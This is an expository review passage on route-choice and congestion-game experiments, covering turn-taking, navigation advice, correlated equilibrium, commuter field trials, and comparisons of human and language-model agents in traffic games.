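The last round gives a better test of motive, because a player who gives way there gets nothing back. Sibly and colleagues told their participants how many rounds there would be. Of the 20 pairs that took turns without chatting, 9 continued through the last round, with one player accepting the worse role. In the other 11, someone defected in the last or second-to-last round. A player who gave way in the last round gave up 1 point in the low-conflict game and 10 points in the high-conflict game, which 5 of the 9 pairs were playing. Some of these players may have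 acted out of habit. When other participants played the high-conflict game five times with different partners, the number of pairs still taking turns in the final round fell from 7 of 16 to 4 of 16, although this decline could be due to chance.

Cooperation fell more sharply in Kaplan and Ruffle's experiment. When values ranged from 101 to 105, players stayed out in about 40 per cent of decisions for much of the game, but in only 5 to 7 per cent in the last round. Kaplan and Ruffle conclude that the cooperation was at least partly strategic.

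A few people who cooperate unconditionally may be enough to make selfish people cooperate too. In the second-to-last round of the Dresden game, a selfish player whose turn it is on the side road can give up 100 points in the hope of 300 in the last round. This is worthwhile if the probability that the partner will then give way is at least one third. By the same calculation, Sibly and colleagues get a threshold of one ninth for low conflict and five ninths for high conflict, so the temptation in Dresden lay between those in their two games.

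Without such beliefs, two selfish players who knew that round 300 was the last would never start taking turns, by backward induction. The printed instructions mentioned payment after 300 rounds, while Helbing and colleagues write of "at least 300 rounds", so it is unclear how certain the end was. Four selfish players are better placed than two to take turns, because their game has a second kind of equilibrium, in which everyone takes the freeway with a probability of three quarters and averages −75. The threat of playing it in the final rounds could deter cheating before then.

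Refusing to take turns isn't clear evidence of selfishness either, since a selfish player would usually earn more by accepting an offer. In the Tasmanian pairs that settled at the equilibrium without chatting, one player had nearly always tried to start alternating, and the other had resisted. Sibly and colleagues interpret this as competitiveness, a dislike of earning less than the partner. The Dresden freeway suits such a person because a player who never leaves it can never fall behind. Confusion could also explain the resistance. Chat removed the resistance completely, which is compatible with both explanations.

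### Does the conflict disappear in large groups?

Helbing and colleagues argue that only experiments with a few players can distinguish the user equilibrium from the system optimum. In their model, the payoff on each road falls by a fixed amount with each additional user. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the payoffs on the empty roads, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the amounts lost per user, the equilibrium puts

(*A*₁ − *A*₂) / (2(*B*₁ + *B*₂))

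more people on road 1 than the optimum does. This number doesn't depend on how many players there are, so as a share of all travellers it shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

The mathematics is correct if the roads stay the same. With the payoffs of the two-person game, the number of people on the freeway at equilibrium exceeds the optimum by three quarters of a person. If 1,000 people used those two roads, and we treat people as divisible, about 251.5 would take the freeway at equilibrium and 250.75 at the optimum. But each person would lose about 75,000 points, because roads designed for two would be jammed. Helbing and colleagues define *B* as inversely proportional to a road's capacity and assume that traffic never exceeds capacity. Under that assumption, the number of travellers can't grow without limit unless the roads grow too.

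Suppose instead that capacity grows in proportion to the number of players, so that 1,000 people have roads 500 times as large as the original pair's. At equilibrium, all 1,000 take the freeway and earn 0 points each. At the optimum, 625 take it and the average payoff is 112.5 points. The conflict is as strong as it was for two people. The 18-player Braess game is a laboratory example of a strong conflict in a larger group.

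*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that on a fixed network whose travel times are polynomials in traffic, the gap in total travel time between selfish and optimal routing vanishes as traffic becomes very heavy or very light. But for any given amount of traffic, there is a network with linear travel times where the gap reaches its maximum of one third. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* shows that as the number of players rises and each one's share of the traffic shrinks, the gap approaches that of the limiting game, which need not be zero. The size of the gap on an actual road network therefore depends on its capacity and traffic. In a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues put it at about 0.5 per cent for typical traffic.

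Helbing and colleagues do not expect drivers to start taking turns on real roads by themselves, because learning takes too long and conditions keep changing. They propose that a route-guidance system assign the turns, and that drivers pay a charge if they take a faster route than the one recommended.

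## Advice to take the slower road: experiments on recommended routes

Most of the pairs that Helbing and colleagues studied in Dresden learned to take turns on the faster road, but none of the groups of 18 or 20 in the Braess experiments found a lasting way to cooperate. A coordinator, such as a navigation company or a road authority, could help large groups cooperate by telling each driver which road to take. Whether drivers would follow the advice probably depends on the coordinator's aim. If the advice leads to the user equilibrium, no driver could do better on another road, but reaching the system optimum usually requires some drivers to take a road that they could see is slower.

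### Advice that serves the driver

Helbing and colleagues tested the first aim in their nine-player game of 2002. Players on road 1 each earned 34 points minus 4 for each user of that road, and players on road 2 each earned 28 minus 6 for each user. In equilibrium, six players take road 1, three take road 2, and everyone earns 10. To make advice useful, the researchers then varied the 34 points between 44 and −6 in a 50-round cycle, which moved the equilibrium number on road 1 between seven and two.

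For 500 rounds, players learned only what they had earned and what they would have earned by switching roads. For another 500, each player also received a personal recommendation. For example, if four players had just used road 1 and equilibrium for the next round required six, the computer advised two of the five players on road 2 to switch and the other seven players to stay.

Without recommendations, the group kept up with the changing equilibrium surprisingly well, but traffic fluctuated about as much as under ordinary public feedback. Recommendations reduced the fluctuation considerably, and they reduced how often players switched roads even more. Helbing and colleagues estimate that they can cut the losses from fluctuation to a third or less. The same nine people played all the treatments in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. However, further sessions with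 other players supported the conclusions.

Players followed about 92 per cent of recommendations to stay but a smaller share of recommendations to move, and their compliance depended on how reliable the advice was. Random errors built into the advice did more harm than constant errors of the same size, perhaps because players can learn to allow for a constant error. Following advice generally earned players more than ignoring it, but their reluctance to move was understandable, because those who changed road still earned less on average than those who stayed.

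A coordinator who knows the compliance rates can allow for them. Suppose 92 per cent of players obey advice to stay but only 56 per cent obey advice to move. To raise the number on road 1 from four to six, the coordinator has to advise four of the five players on road 2 to move, rather than just two. In a simulation, *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) used this approach to pursue the system optimum. Total travel time was about 2.5 per cent higher than with perfect compliance, even when the coordinator had to learn the compliance rates from data. But the simulation did not let compliance vary with the situation, so it cannot show what happens when drivers resent particular advice.

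Helbing and colleagues argue that if a coordinator aimed at the system optimum, users would soon notice that the advice did not serve them, and compliance would gradually fall. They argue that only a change in payoffs, such as a toll, would solve this problem. They did not test this prediction, although the group could have done better than the equilibrium in their game with changing conditions. In the worst conditions, the group lost 126 points at equilibrium, with two players on road 1, but would have lost 98 with four players there.

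They did try charging for recommendations. Few players bought any, which made the advice less reliable, and the group's performance fell.

### Advice that is worth following because it is private

A third aim, between these two, is to give advice that improves on the user equilibrium and that selfish drivers would still follow. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A coordinator draws a recommendation for each player by a method that everyone knows, and players see only their own. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having seen their recommendation, expects to gain by disobeying it when everyone else obeys.

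Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a highway that always takes 20 minutes and a bridge that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 users. One day in four, an incident adds 10 minutes to the bridge trip. A coordinator knows about incidents in advance, but the drivers do not. Each day the coordinator picks drivers at random, 750 on clear days and 250 on incident days, and advises them to take the bridge and everyone else to take the highway.

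| | Bridge users, clear day | Bridge users, incident day | Average journey, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about incidents | 750 | 750 | 20 |
| Everybody knows about incidents | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Private advice | 750 | 250 | 18.75 |
| System optimum | 500 | 0 | 18.125 |

The advice delivers two thirds of the possible saving, and drivers have no reason to disobey it:

1. A driver with advice to take the bridge can infer that the day is clear with a probability of 90 per cent. The bridge takes 17.5 minutes on clear days and 22.5 on incident days, so the expected journey is 18 minutes, which beats the highway.
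2. A driver with advice to take the highway can infer only that the day is equally likely to be clear or not. The bridge would take 20 minutes on average, so switching gains nothing.

The second driver cannot tell whether they are making way for others on a clear day or avoiding an incident. If the coordinator announced the conditions publicly, more drivers would take the bridge on clear days, until it was no quicker than the highway. The example adapts one about firms entering a market, from *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025). The paper also proves that in games of this kind, a coordinator can choose the advice so that every equilibrium leads to the intended traffic.

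Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* that, without uncertainty about the rules that determine travel times, advice that selfish drivers would follow cannot improve on the user equilibrium if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

In the bridge example, if there were no incidents, a coordinator could vary only the number of drivers advised to take the bridge. Drivers would be more likely to get that advice on days when many others did too and the bridge was slow, and more likely to be advised to take the highway on days when the bridge was quick. Any variation would therefore give one of the two groups a reason to switch, so both would follow the advice only if it kept the bridge at 20 minutes every day.

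This limit does not apply to small groups, where in some games the best advice can outperform the best equilibrium without advice by an arbitrarily large factor. It also does not apply when an option improves as more people choose it, like the carpool route that Mak and colleagues tested.

### One student at a time

In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) tested whether people would follow such advice. Nearly all earlier experiments on correlated equilibrium had involved two players with two choices each. Zhu and Savla report that participants in those experiments followed advice more when they understood how it arose, when it made both players better off than a Nash equilibrium would, and when they trusted the other player to follow it too.

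In the new experiment, 33 undergraduates in Los Angeles each made 100 choices among three routes while a computer simulated the other drivers. Road conditions varied at random among five states. The students saw a forecast of each route's travel time in every state, a recommended route, and a rating out of five summarising earlier participants' opinions of the advice. After each choice, they saw the actual times and rated the recommendation.

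Overall, the students followed about 87 per cent of the recommendations. The displayed rating started at 2.5 in each session and reached about 4.7 by the end of the last one. Students followed the recommendations more often when the rating was higher.

This result is weaker than it looks because Zhu and Savla had told the students to follow the advice with a likelihood proportional to the rating, so the link partly reflects obedience to the experimenters. The rating slider also defaulted to five, and 24 of the 33 students left it at or returned it to five in at least half of their rounds. Each student earned $10 for taking part and up to $10 more for making choices similar to those of earlier participants, rather than for short travel times.

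If everyone followed the recommendations, total travel cost would be about 13 per cent lower than in the equilibrium without advice. This saving was calculated rather than measured, because the students' choices did not affect the simulated traffic in the same round. The students were also not asked to make a sacrifice, because the method used to generate the recommendations made following them the best choice on average.

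### How many defectors undo the gain?

When conditions are known, a coordinator can improve on the user equilibrium only by asking some drivers to take the slower road. This is more attractive if drivers take turns. In the ten-driver example, sending half the drivers to the fixed road and half to the variable road, and swapping them daily, would cut everyone's average journey from 10 minutes to 7.5.

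Suppose some drivers ignore the advice and always take the variable road. On any day, half of these defectors should have taken the fixed road, so every two defectors add one user to the variable road.

| Defectors | Average journey of a defector | Average journey of an obedient driver | Share of the group's saving that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 7.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 96% |
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 84% |
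| 6 | 8 | 9 | 64% |
| 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 10 | | 0% |

The saving lost grows with the square of the number of defectors, so the first few do little damage. About seven defectors eliminate half the saving, and all ten eliminate it entirely. Obedient drivers are always better off than they would be at the user equilibrium, but they see defectors doing better still, which may tempt them to defect too. The first driver to defect cuts their own average journey from 7.5 minutes to 5.5, and defecting remains tempting until eight drivers have done it.

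In other networks, fewer defections undo the gain. The number needed on a given day equals the number of people who would have to change routes to move from the optimum to the equilibrium. This is five in the ten-driver example but only one in the four-player Dresden game.

Advice may also fail to help if it reaches only some of the drivers. In Hartman's bridge game, even if as many as seven players always obeyed advice to take the highway, the group would gain nothing, because selfish players would fill the bridge.

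### Recommendations with and without rewards

Klein and Ben-Elia (2018), in *Emergence of cooperative route-choice*, tested system-optimal recommendations in a laboratory at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Participants chose repeatedly between two roads. A coordinator recommended roads so as to divide participants as the system optimum required, and some participants also received rewards for complying and penalties for refusing.

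An earlier conference paper, *System optimal ATIS as a congestion management instrument* (2017), gives the reasoning behind the design (ATIS stands for advanced travel information services). People might accept a slow trip when their turn comes if they know that occasional slow trips make trips shorter on average. In the experiment, participants earned money by saving travel time, so accepting a slower trip reduced their pay.

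In preliminary results from 2017, rewards and penalties had a significant effect, while recommendations alone did not. Klein and Ben-Elia later concluded that recommendations were necessary for cooperation and that the incentives made it emerge much more efficiently. Both findings can hold, since recommendations can be necessary without being sufficient. Participants adapted to the recommendations in four different ways. Klein and Ben-Elia infer from response times that combining recommendations with incentives made people deliberate more and comply more.

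When drivers are penalized for refusing a recommendation, however, their compliance is weak evidence that they are willing to sacrifice their own time. The penalty works like a toll on the faster road, so a selfish driver will obey if the penalty exceeds the value of the time lost. The recommendation still matters because it determines whose turn it is to take the slower road, which a toll alone does not.

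*An agent-based model of the emergence of cooperation* (Klein, Levy and Ben-Elia, 2018), a simulation study by the same group, starts from the observation that incentives such as rewards and punishments often provide no lasting remedy for congestion.

### What commuters say and what they do

A field experiment in the Dutch city of Enschede in January and February 2017 tested whether commuters would give up actual travel time, rather than laboratory money. For five weeks, 28 car commuters received route advice on their phones 15 minutes before they usually left for work. On two working days a week, the advice was to relieve congestion by taking a detour that added 2 to 7 minutes. On the other days, it was to take their usual route. Most of them had said at least a month earlier whether they would follow such advice. In a separate online questionnaire, 211 people considered detours of 3 or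 7 minutes on a hypothetical usual trip of 28 minutes.

| Situation | Share of choices that followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Real commute, usual route advised | 88% |
| Real commute, detour advised | 31% |
| Commuters' earlier statements about the detour | 41% |
| Questionnaire, comparable hypothetical detours | 57% |

Participants were only entered in prize draws, so their choices did not affect their pay. But the commuters gave up time, while the questionnaire respondents gave up nothing, and the difference between 31 and 57 per cent suggests that stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. Intentions still partly predicted behaviour, since commuters who had said they would take the detour did so in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the others. Djavadian and colleagues found slightly lower compliance, 21 to 28 per cent, in a 2014 laboratory study that offered points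 as well as advice.

Even 31 per cent may overstate the effect of the advice. The same commuters left their usual route on 12 per cent of the days when they were advised to take it, so some of the detours might have happened anyway. The 31 per cent figure also comes from only 116 choices by 25 people, who differed widely in how readily they complied.

In the questionnaire, people were less willing to accept a longer detour. On the road, the length of the detour made no detectable difference, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Only 3 of the 13 commuters who explained a refusal said the detour was too long.

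Trust mattered more in their explanations. Some refused because they saw no heavy traffic on their usual route or expected the detour to be congested too. Others doubted that one driver could make a difference. Nobody said they didn't want to help, though they may have been reluctant to admit this to a researcher.

Telling drivers how many others comply may help, but the evidence comes only from questionnaire answers about hypothetical choices. Respondents were more willing to take the detour when the message gave the percentage of other drivers who took it than when it contained a bare recommendation. Messages that explained the purpose of the detour, or presented it more attractively, also worked better. On the road, the researchers tested only the explanation against the bare recommendation and found no difference.

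The experiment also provides little evidence about fairness. The researchers limited the detours to two days a week so that nobody would feel permanently exploited, but there were too few participants for traffic to improve on the days when they took their usual route. A full rotation scheme might achieve higher compliance, because drivers who complied would get quicker trips in return, or lower compliance, because they would notice others ignoring the advice.

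Advice can help even if most drivers ignore it. In the ten-driver example, if 31 per cent of the drivers advised to take the fixed road did so and everyone else took the variable road, the group would still get about half of the possible saving. However, drivers who follow the advice in that example give up as much as 4 minutes on a 10-minute trip, a larger sacrifice than in the Enschede detours.

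### When drivers ignore small savings

The proof that advice cannot improve on the user equilibrium under known conditions assumes that drivers will ignore advice for any saving, however small. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, relax this assumption. In their model, drivers follow advice unless they expect to save more than a certain amount by ignoring it, just as drivers with an indifference band tolerate a slightly slower road.

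If drivers tolerate slightly slower routes, a coordinator can achieve a large share of the possible time saving. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a fixed road that takes 10 minutes and a variable road that takes one minute per 100 users. If drivers ignore savings of up to a minute, the coordinator can keep 100 of them on the fixed road. The other 900 then save a minute each, which is 36 per cent of the largest possible total saving. A tolerance of two minutes allows 64 per cent, and five minutes would allow all of it.

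Wang and Anastasopoulos study several navigation companies at once, each looking after only its own customers. On a Braess network, more tolerant drivers could reduce travel costs, but costs could remain above both the system optimum and what a single coordinator could achieve with equally tolerant drivers.

Competition can also help if the companies use the same roads every day. In *When Competition Helps*, Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) consider companies that route cars over two roads, one with a fixed travel time and one whose travel time depends on traffic. Each company starts by splitting its cars equally between the roads, as the system optimum requires. If one company sends too many cars to the faster road, the others route more selfishly for several days, so it gains nothing by cheating.

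Geffner and colleagues prove that this arrangement can sustain the optimum when each company controls less than a quarter of the cars and both companies and passengers care enough about the future. They rule out punishments that hurt every company at once, so a single company could not enforce the arrangement, because it would have to punish itself. The model covers disobedience only by groups of cars large enough to affect traffic, so it does not explain why a lone driver, whose defection nobody would notice, should obey.

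A third way to improve on the user equilibrium relies on drivers' mistakes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* simulates 100 to 900 drivers on a Braess network. Each driver learns how well each route has performed after each signal from a coordinator. The coordinator, who knows what the drivers have learned, chooses signals that make the shortcut look worse than it is, which moves traffic close to the system optimum. Signals that never change have no effect, and the study suggests that this method could not steer drivers who eventually learn the best route for themselves.

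None of these three models has been tested with human drivers, who may not learn like the simulated ones and might stop trusting a coordinator who misled them. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put people in a two-road game, but it studied a shared warning, not advice to individual drivers to take the slower road.

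## Groups of people and AI agents on the same two roads

Advice and traffic reports affect traffic only through how travellers respond to them, and people and AI systems can respond to the same message in opposite ways. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari of the University of Tokyo tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. In August and September 2026, they ran the same route-choice game with groups of people, groups of language-model agents and mixed groups.

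The game has two identical roads. Each road takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes when *n* of the *N* travellers choose it. In a group of 20, an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and anyone who switched roads would need 64 minutes. The even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so the game tests how well a group coordinates but can't show whether anyone is altruistic.

If a share *p* of the travellers takes one road, the average trip lasts 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes. The imbalance is the average distance between *p* and one half. It is 0 if traffic always splits evenly and 0.5 if everyone always takes the same road.

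### Twelve groups of people

The human experiment had 240 participants, recruited online, who played 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Before each choice, six groups saw the previous day's travel times on both roads. The other six saw a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, and a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, which might then become congested. Everyone could also see their own last five trips. A bonus of up to £2 depended only on the participant's own average travel time, with each minute worth 2.5 pence.

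| Rounds 6 to 40 | Travel times | Tip and warning | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average trip, minutes | 62.0 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| Share changing road each round | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| Share choosing the previously less crowded road | 51% | 51% | 50% |

Individual participants did not choose at random, although the totals were close to what coin-tossing would produce. Some people usually took the road that had been less crowded ("direct responders" in the Bonn experiment's terms), and others usually avoided it ("contrary responders"). With the tip and warning, the share of rounds in which a person followed the tip had a standard deviation of 0.27 across participants, three times what identical coin-tossers would produce. These habits lasted, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and second halves of the session. Followers and avoiders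 roughly cancelled out, which kept the average close to one half.

Their own accounts fit this. Of the 119 people who answered the questionnaire after playing with the warning, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking road and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch.

People who received both the tip and the warning avoided the crowding that the same message caused among AI agents. No human group received the tip without the warning, so these results can't isolate the warning's effect.

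### One warning and fifty agents

In the main computer experiment, groups of 50 agents played 60 rounds. Each agent's choice came from a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, without its optional reasoning step. The prompt contained a description of the roads, the agent's last five trips, the day's message and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. Ten groups played with each of four messages. The last two columns of the table split the average trip's time above 60 minutes into two parts.

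| Daily message | Average trip, minutes | Share changing road | Share choosing the previously less crowded road | Excess from bias | Excess from variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% | 34 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% | 4% | 34 | 0.2 |
| People, tip and warning | 62 | 46% | 51% | under 0.1 | about 2 |

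With the tip alone, the agents split fairly evenly between the two roads. When the warning was added, an average of 48 of the 50 agents took the same road and kept taking it. Every day, the message correctly said which road was nearly empty and warned that many drivers would move to it. Almost every agent stayed off that road, so the prediction was wrong, and the next day's message was usually the same.

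With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If one agent switched roads, its trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, 69 minutes less, and the agents still on the crowded road would also have shorter trips. The crowding is therefore not an equilibrium, nor does it reflect a conflict between private and group interests. Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten games to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every group.

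The agents had to give a one-sentence reason for each choice. In one game with the warning, 89 per cent of these reasons mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one of them. This fits the explanation that the agents were trying to outguess each other, although a model's stated reason may not reflect how it chose.

To see where the excess comes from, let *f* be the share of travellers who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. Putting *f* in place of *p* in the formula above and averaging over many days gives an average trip, in minutes, of

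60 + 160[(mean of *f* − ½)² + variance of *f*].

The first term in the brackets is bias, a lasting tendency to choose or avoid yesterday's quieter road. The second is variation in that tendency from day to day. Nearly all the agents without a message moved to yesterday's quieter road, so the crowd changed roads every day. These large daily swings count as bias rather than variation because they were so predictable. Agents with the warning had the opposite habit, which hurt them about as much because 96 and 4 per cent are almost equally far from one half.

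A traveller in a biased group can expect a faster trip by taking the road that the majority doesn't. No such simple rule helps when *f* varies unpredictably around one half, as it did in the human groups.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. Agents who saw only travel times chose the quieter road 69.5 per cent of the time, and agents with the warning did so 3.8 per cent of the time. If a fraction *x* of the group gets the warning and the rest get travel times, half the group will choose the quieter road on average when 0.695 − 0.657*x* = 0.5, or *x* = 0.30. When 12 of the 50 agents got the warning, the average trip took 63.5 minutes, compared with 71 when none did and 95 when all did. The researchers had to send the agents different messages to create this mixture of biases, whereas the human groups were mixed even when everyone read the same message.

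### People take the road that agents avoid

Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20, all with the tip and warning. They knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones. The agents were not told about the people. If every agent avoided the tipped road, a certain share of the people would have to follow the tip for none of them to gain by switching. The table's fourth column gives this share.

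| Agents | People | People following the tip | Needed for equilibrium among people | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 51% | 50% | 61.8 | | 61.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 65% | 67% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 83% | 100% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 91% | 100% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | 0 | | | | 96 | 96 |

With five agents, the people compensated almost perfectly, and everyone's trip took about 61 minutes. With 15 agents, the five people were too few to compensate. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, an average of 70. The groups in the experiment averaged within a minute of that. An agent that switched roads alone would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44.

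People learned this during the session. In rounds 2 to 5, they followed the tip 62 to 64 per cent of the time in groups with 10 or 15 agents. In the last ten rounds, they followed it 87 per cent of the time with 10 agents and 95 per cent with 15. They did this without accurately knowing what share of the players were agents. On average, they guessed 63 per cent when the true share was 25 per cent, and 69 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

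Across the mixed groups, people responded simply to their own trips, changing road 73 per cent of the time after a slow trip and 22 per cent after a fast one. In the all-human groups with the same message, people changed road 47 per cent of the time after a slow trip and 43 per cent after a fast one.

Imbalance averaged 0.07 with 5 agents, 0.09 with 10 and 0.26 with 15. It was higher with 15 agents than with 5 in all eight sets of three groups, which gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent. However, some sets shared recruitment sessions, and if those sharing a session are counted as one observation, there are too few observations for any result to reach the 5 per cent level. Arithmetic still supports the main difference, because imbalance is at least 0.25 whenever 15 of the 20 players take the same road.

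The agents lost nothing by taking an 80-minute trip in a game. Ezaki and colleagues point out that if people let such agents choose for them, those people might have to make the long trips, and a good group average could hide this. Nobody in the experiment let an agent choose for them, so this remains a hypothesis.

### The effect depends on the model and the prompt

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning using other models and settings. The table gives the average trip time in minutes over five games of 50 agents each.

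| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 | 90 |

The increase of about 30 minutes is therefore specific to one model and setting. The increases for Claude and Gemini were small because two effects partly offset each other. The warning made their agents avoid the tipped road more, which added 11 to 13 minutes of bias, but it also made them more consistent, which removed 5 to 10 minutes of variation. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini agents crowd less under the warning. The newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning than without it, and its agents crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip.

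The warning's effect also depended on its wording. With one paraphrase, GPT-5.4 mini's average trip stayed at 95 minutes, while another reduced it to 83. The agents were also told to think about how other drivers would react, whereas the human participants were not, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Giving both groups matching instructions would make the comparison fairer.

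### Can language models stand in for participants?

If language models behaved like people, researchers could use them to try out experiments or transport policies cheaply. *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* proposes that governments could simulate new policies this way when they have no historical data. The comparisons so far suggest this would be risky.

Goodyear and colleagues ran the 18-player Braess game with agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. They varied only how the prompt presented earlier rounds. Some agents received a full transcript, including their own earlier answers, while others received a short summary. Some were told their payoffs, while others were told their regret, meaning how much more they would have earned on the best route. Some were also told how many agents had taken each route.

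| Information about earlier rounds | Average number on the link, full transcript | Average number on the link, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff and everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoff and own choices | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret and own choices | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The human groups averaged 14.82 players on the link, below the equilibrium of 18. The agents in the first row received the same kind of feedback as the people but used the link far less. The closest match to the human average, 15.90, came from agents that had less information than the people. Without the human data, a researcher could not have known which prompt to trust.

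Agents with full transcripts appear to have coordinated badly, even though their figure of 4.74 is close to the system optimum of two to four and could be mistaken for cooperation. On the network without the link, only about 15 per cent of them took the less popular route in a typical round, when half should have. The more popular route kept changing, so the two routes still averaged 9.03 and 8.97 users over the game, almost exactly the human averages.

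*AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* found a similar problem when it compared five language models with the Tianjin students. On the Bonn roads, an average of 10.3 of the 16 GPT-4o agents took the main road, close to the students' 10.6. But the standard deviation was 5.5 for GPT-4o and 1.95 for the students. The older GPT-3.5 was much closer to the students, at about 2.2.

The researchers gave each GPT-4o agent its own age, income and personality, but the agents still tended to choose the same road. One reason may be that the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because Goodyear and colleagues saw such crowding at a temperature of 1 and Ezaki and colleagues saw it at 0.7.

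In *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared 75 students with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on a network with an expressway and two local roads. Each kind of participant formed five groups of 15, which made four route choices a day for 40 simulated days.

| | Average travel time per choice | Route changes per traveller per day |
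|---|---|---|
| Students | 18.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.7 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 1.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 0.71 |

At the user equilibrium, the average is 16.0. The GPT-3.5 agents changed routes far less often than the students, and the GPT-4o agents far more often. The much simpler reinforcement-learning program resembled the students more closely than either language model. Wang and colleagues attribute the language models' mismatch partly to a lack of variety among the agents. Most GPT-3.5 agents kept to one route regardless of traffic, while too many GPT-4o agents switched to whichever route had just been fastest.

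Fitting each agent to a real person could restore some variety. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, tried this with one of the student groups. A second language model wrote a description of each student's decision rules and kept revisions that better predicted that student's choices. After 80 rounds of training, the fitted agents predicted 66 per cent of the choices in the next 80 rounds, compared with 55 per cent for agents that had only a memory of past trips. Two versions built on standard theories of learning predicted 41 per cent, worse than guessing between the two routes.

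The improvement is less impressive compared with a rule that needs no language model, which is to predict that each student will take the route they chose most often in the first 80 rounds. The route shares that Liu and colleagues report for each student imply that this rule would have been right 62 per cent of the time. Fitting also requires a record of each person's choices, so it can extend a human experiment but not replace one.

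## Real commuters: do the laboratory results carry over to roads

In most of the experiments so far, participants picked one of a few routes on a screen and earned a little money for saving time. Drivers in a city have thousands of routes, whose travel times change with weather and accidents. They also have habits, errands and favourite roads. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* therefore calls it unclear whether the laboratory results carry over to real roads. It adds that each road's travel time in the laboratory follows a simple formula, whereas congestion on one real road can affect another.

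The common complaint that laboratory players know the travel times in advance applies only to some experiments. In Bonn and Tianjin, participants never saw the formulas and had to learn from experience, as commuters do. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* makes a similar argument for assuming that drivers know travel times. Commuting is habitual, so drivers should be well informed, at least about routes they might plausibly choose. Researchers can check this by tracking drivers.

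### How many drivers take the fastest route?

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, followed cars around Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks in 2008. They recruited 190 people who drove to work alone and whose commutes were likely to be affected by the reopening of a collapsed highway bridge. Some of the GPS devices failed, which left 143 records. Zhu and Levinson used the tracked cars to estimate the average speed on each road at different times of day, then calculated the fastest route for every trip from these speeds.

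| | All trips | Commutes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the fastest route | 34% | 13.5% |
| Differing from it by no more than 10% | about 40% | 21.7% |

Most of the detours added little time. About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90 per cent took less than 5 minutes longer. But 5 minutes is a fifth of the area's average commute, and about 30 per cent of commutes took at least 20 per cent longer than necessary.

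Based on the data, Zhu and Levinson reject the assumption that people take the fastest route. However, the share of drivers on one route is a poor test of Wardrop's principle, which allows several routes to be equally fast. At the Bonn equilibrium, a third of players use the side road, and none of the others could save time by switching. If a computer program picked the side road as the fastest route, only that third would pass the test.

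The extra time is a better measure, but it is probably too high. Some of the speed estimates came from little more than ten observations, and the program searching for the fastest route will favour roads on which the few tracked cars happened to be quick. A detour to drop off a child could also count as a poor route choice. Because the program used average speeds, a driver who avoided an accident could appear to have chosen badly.

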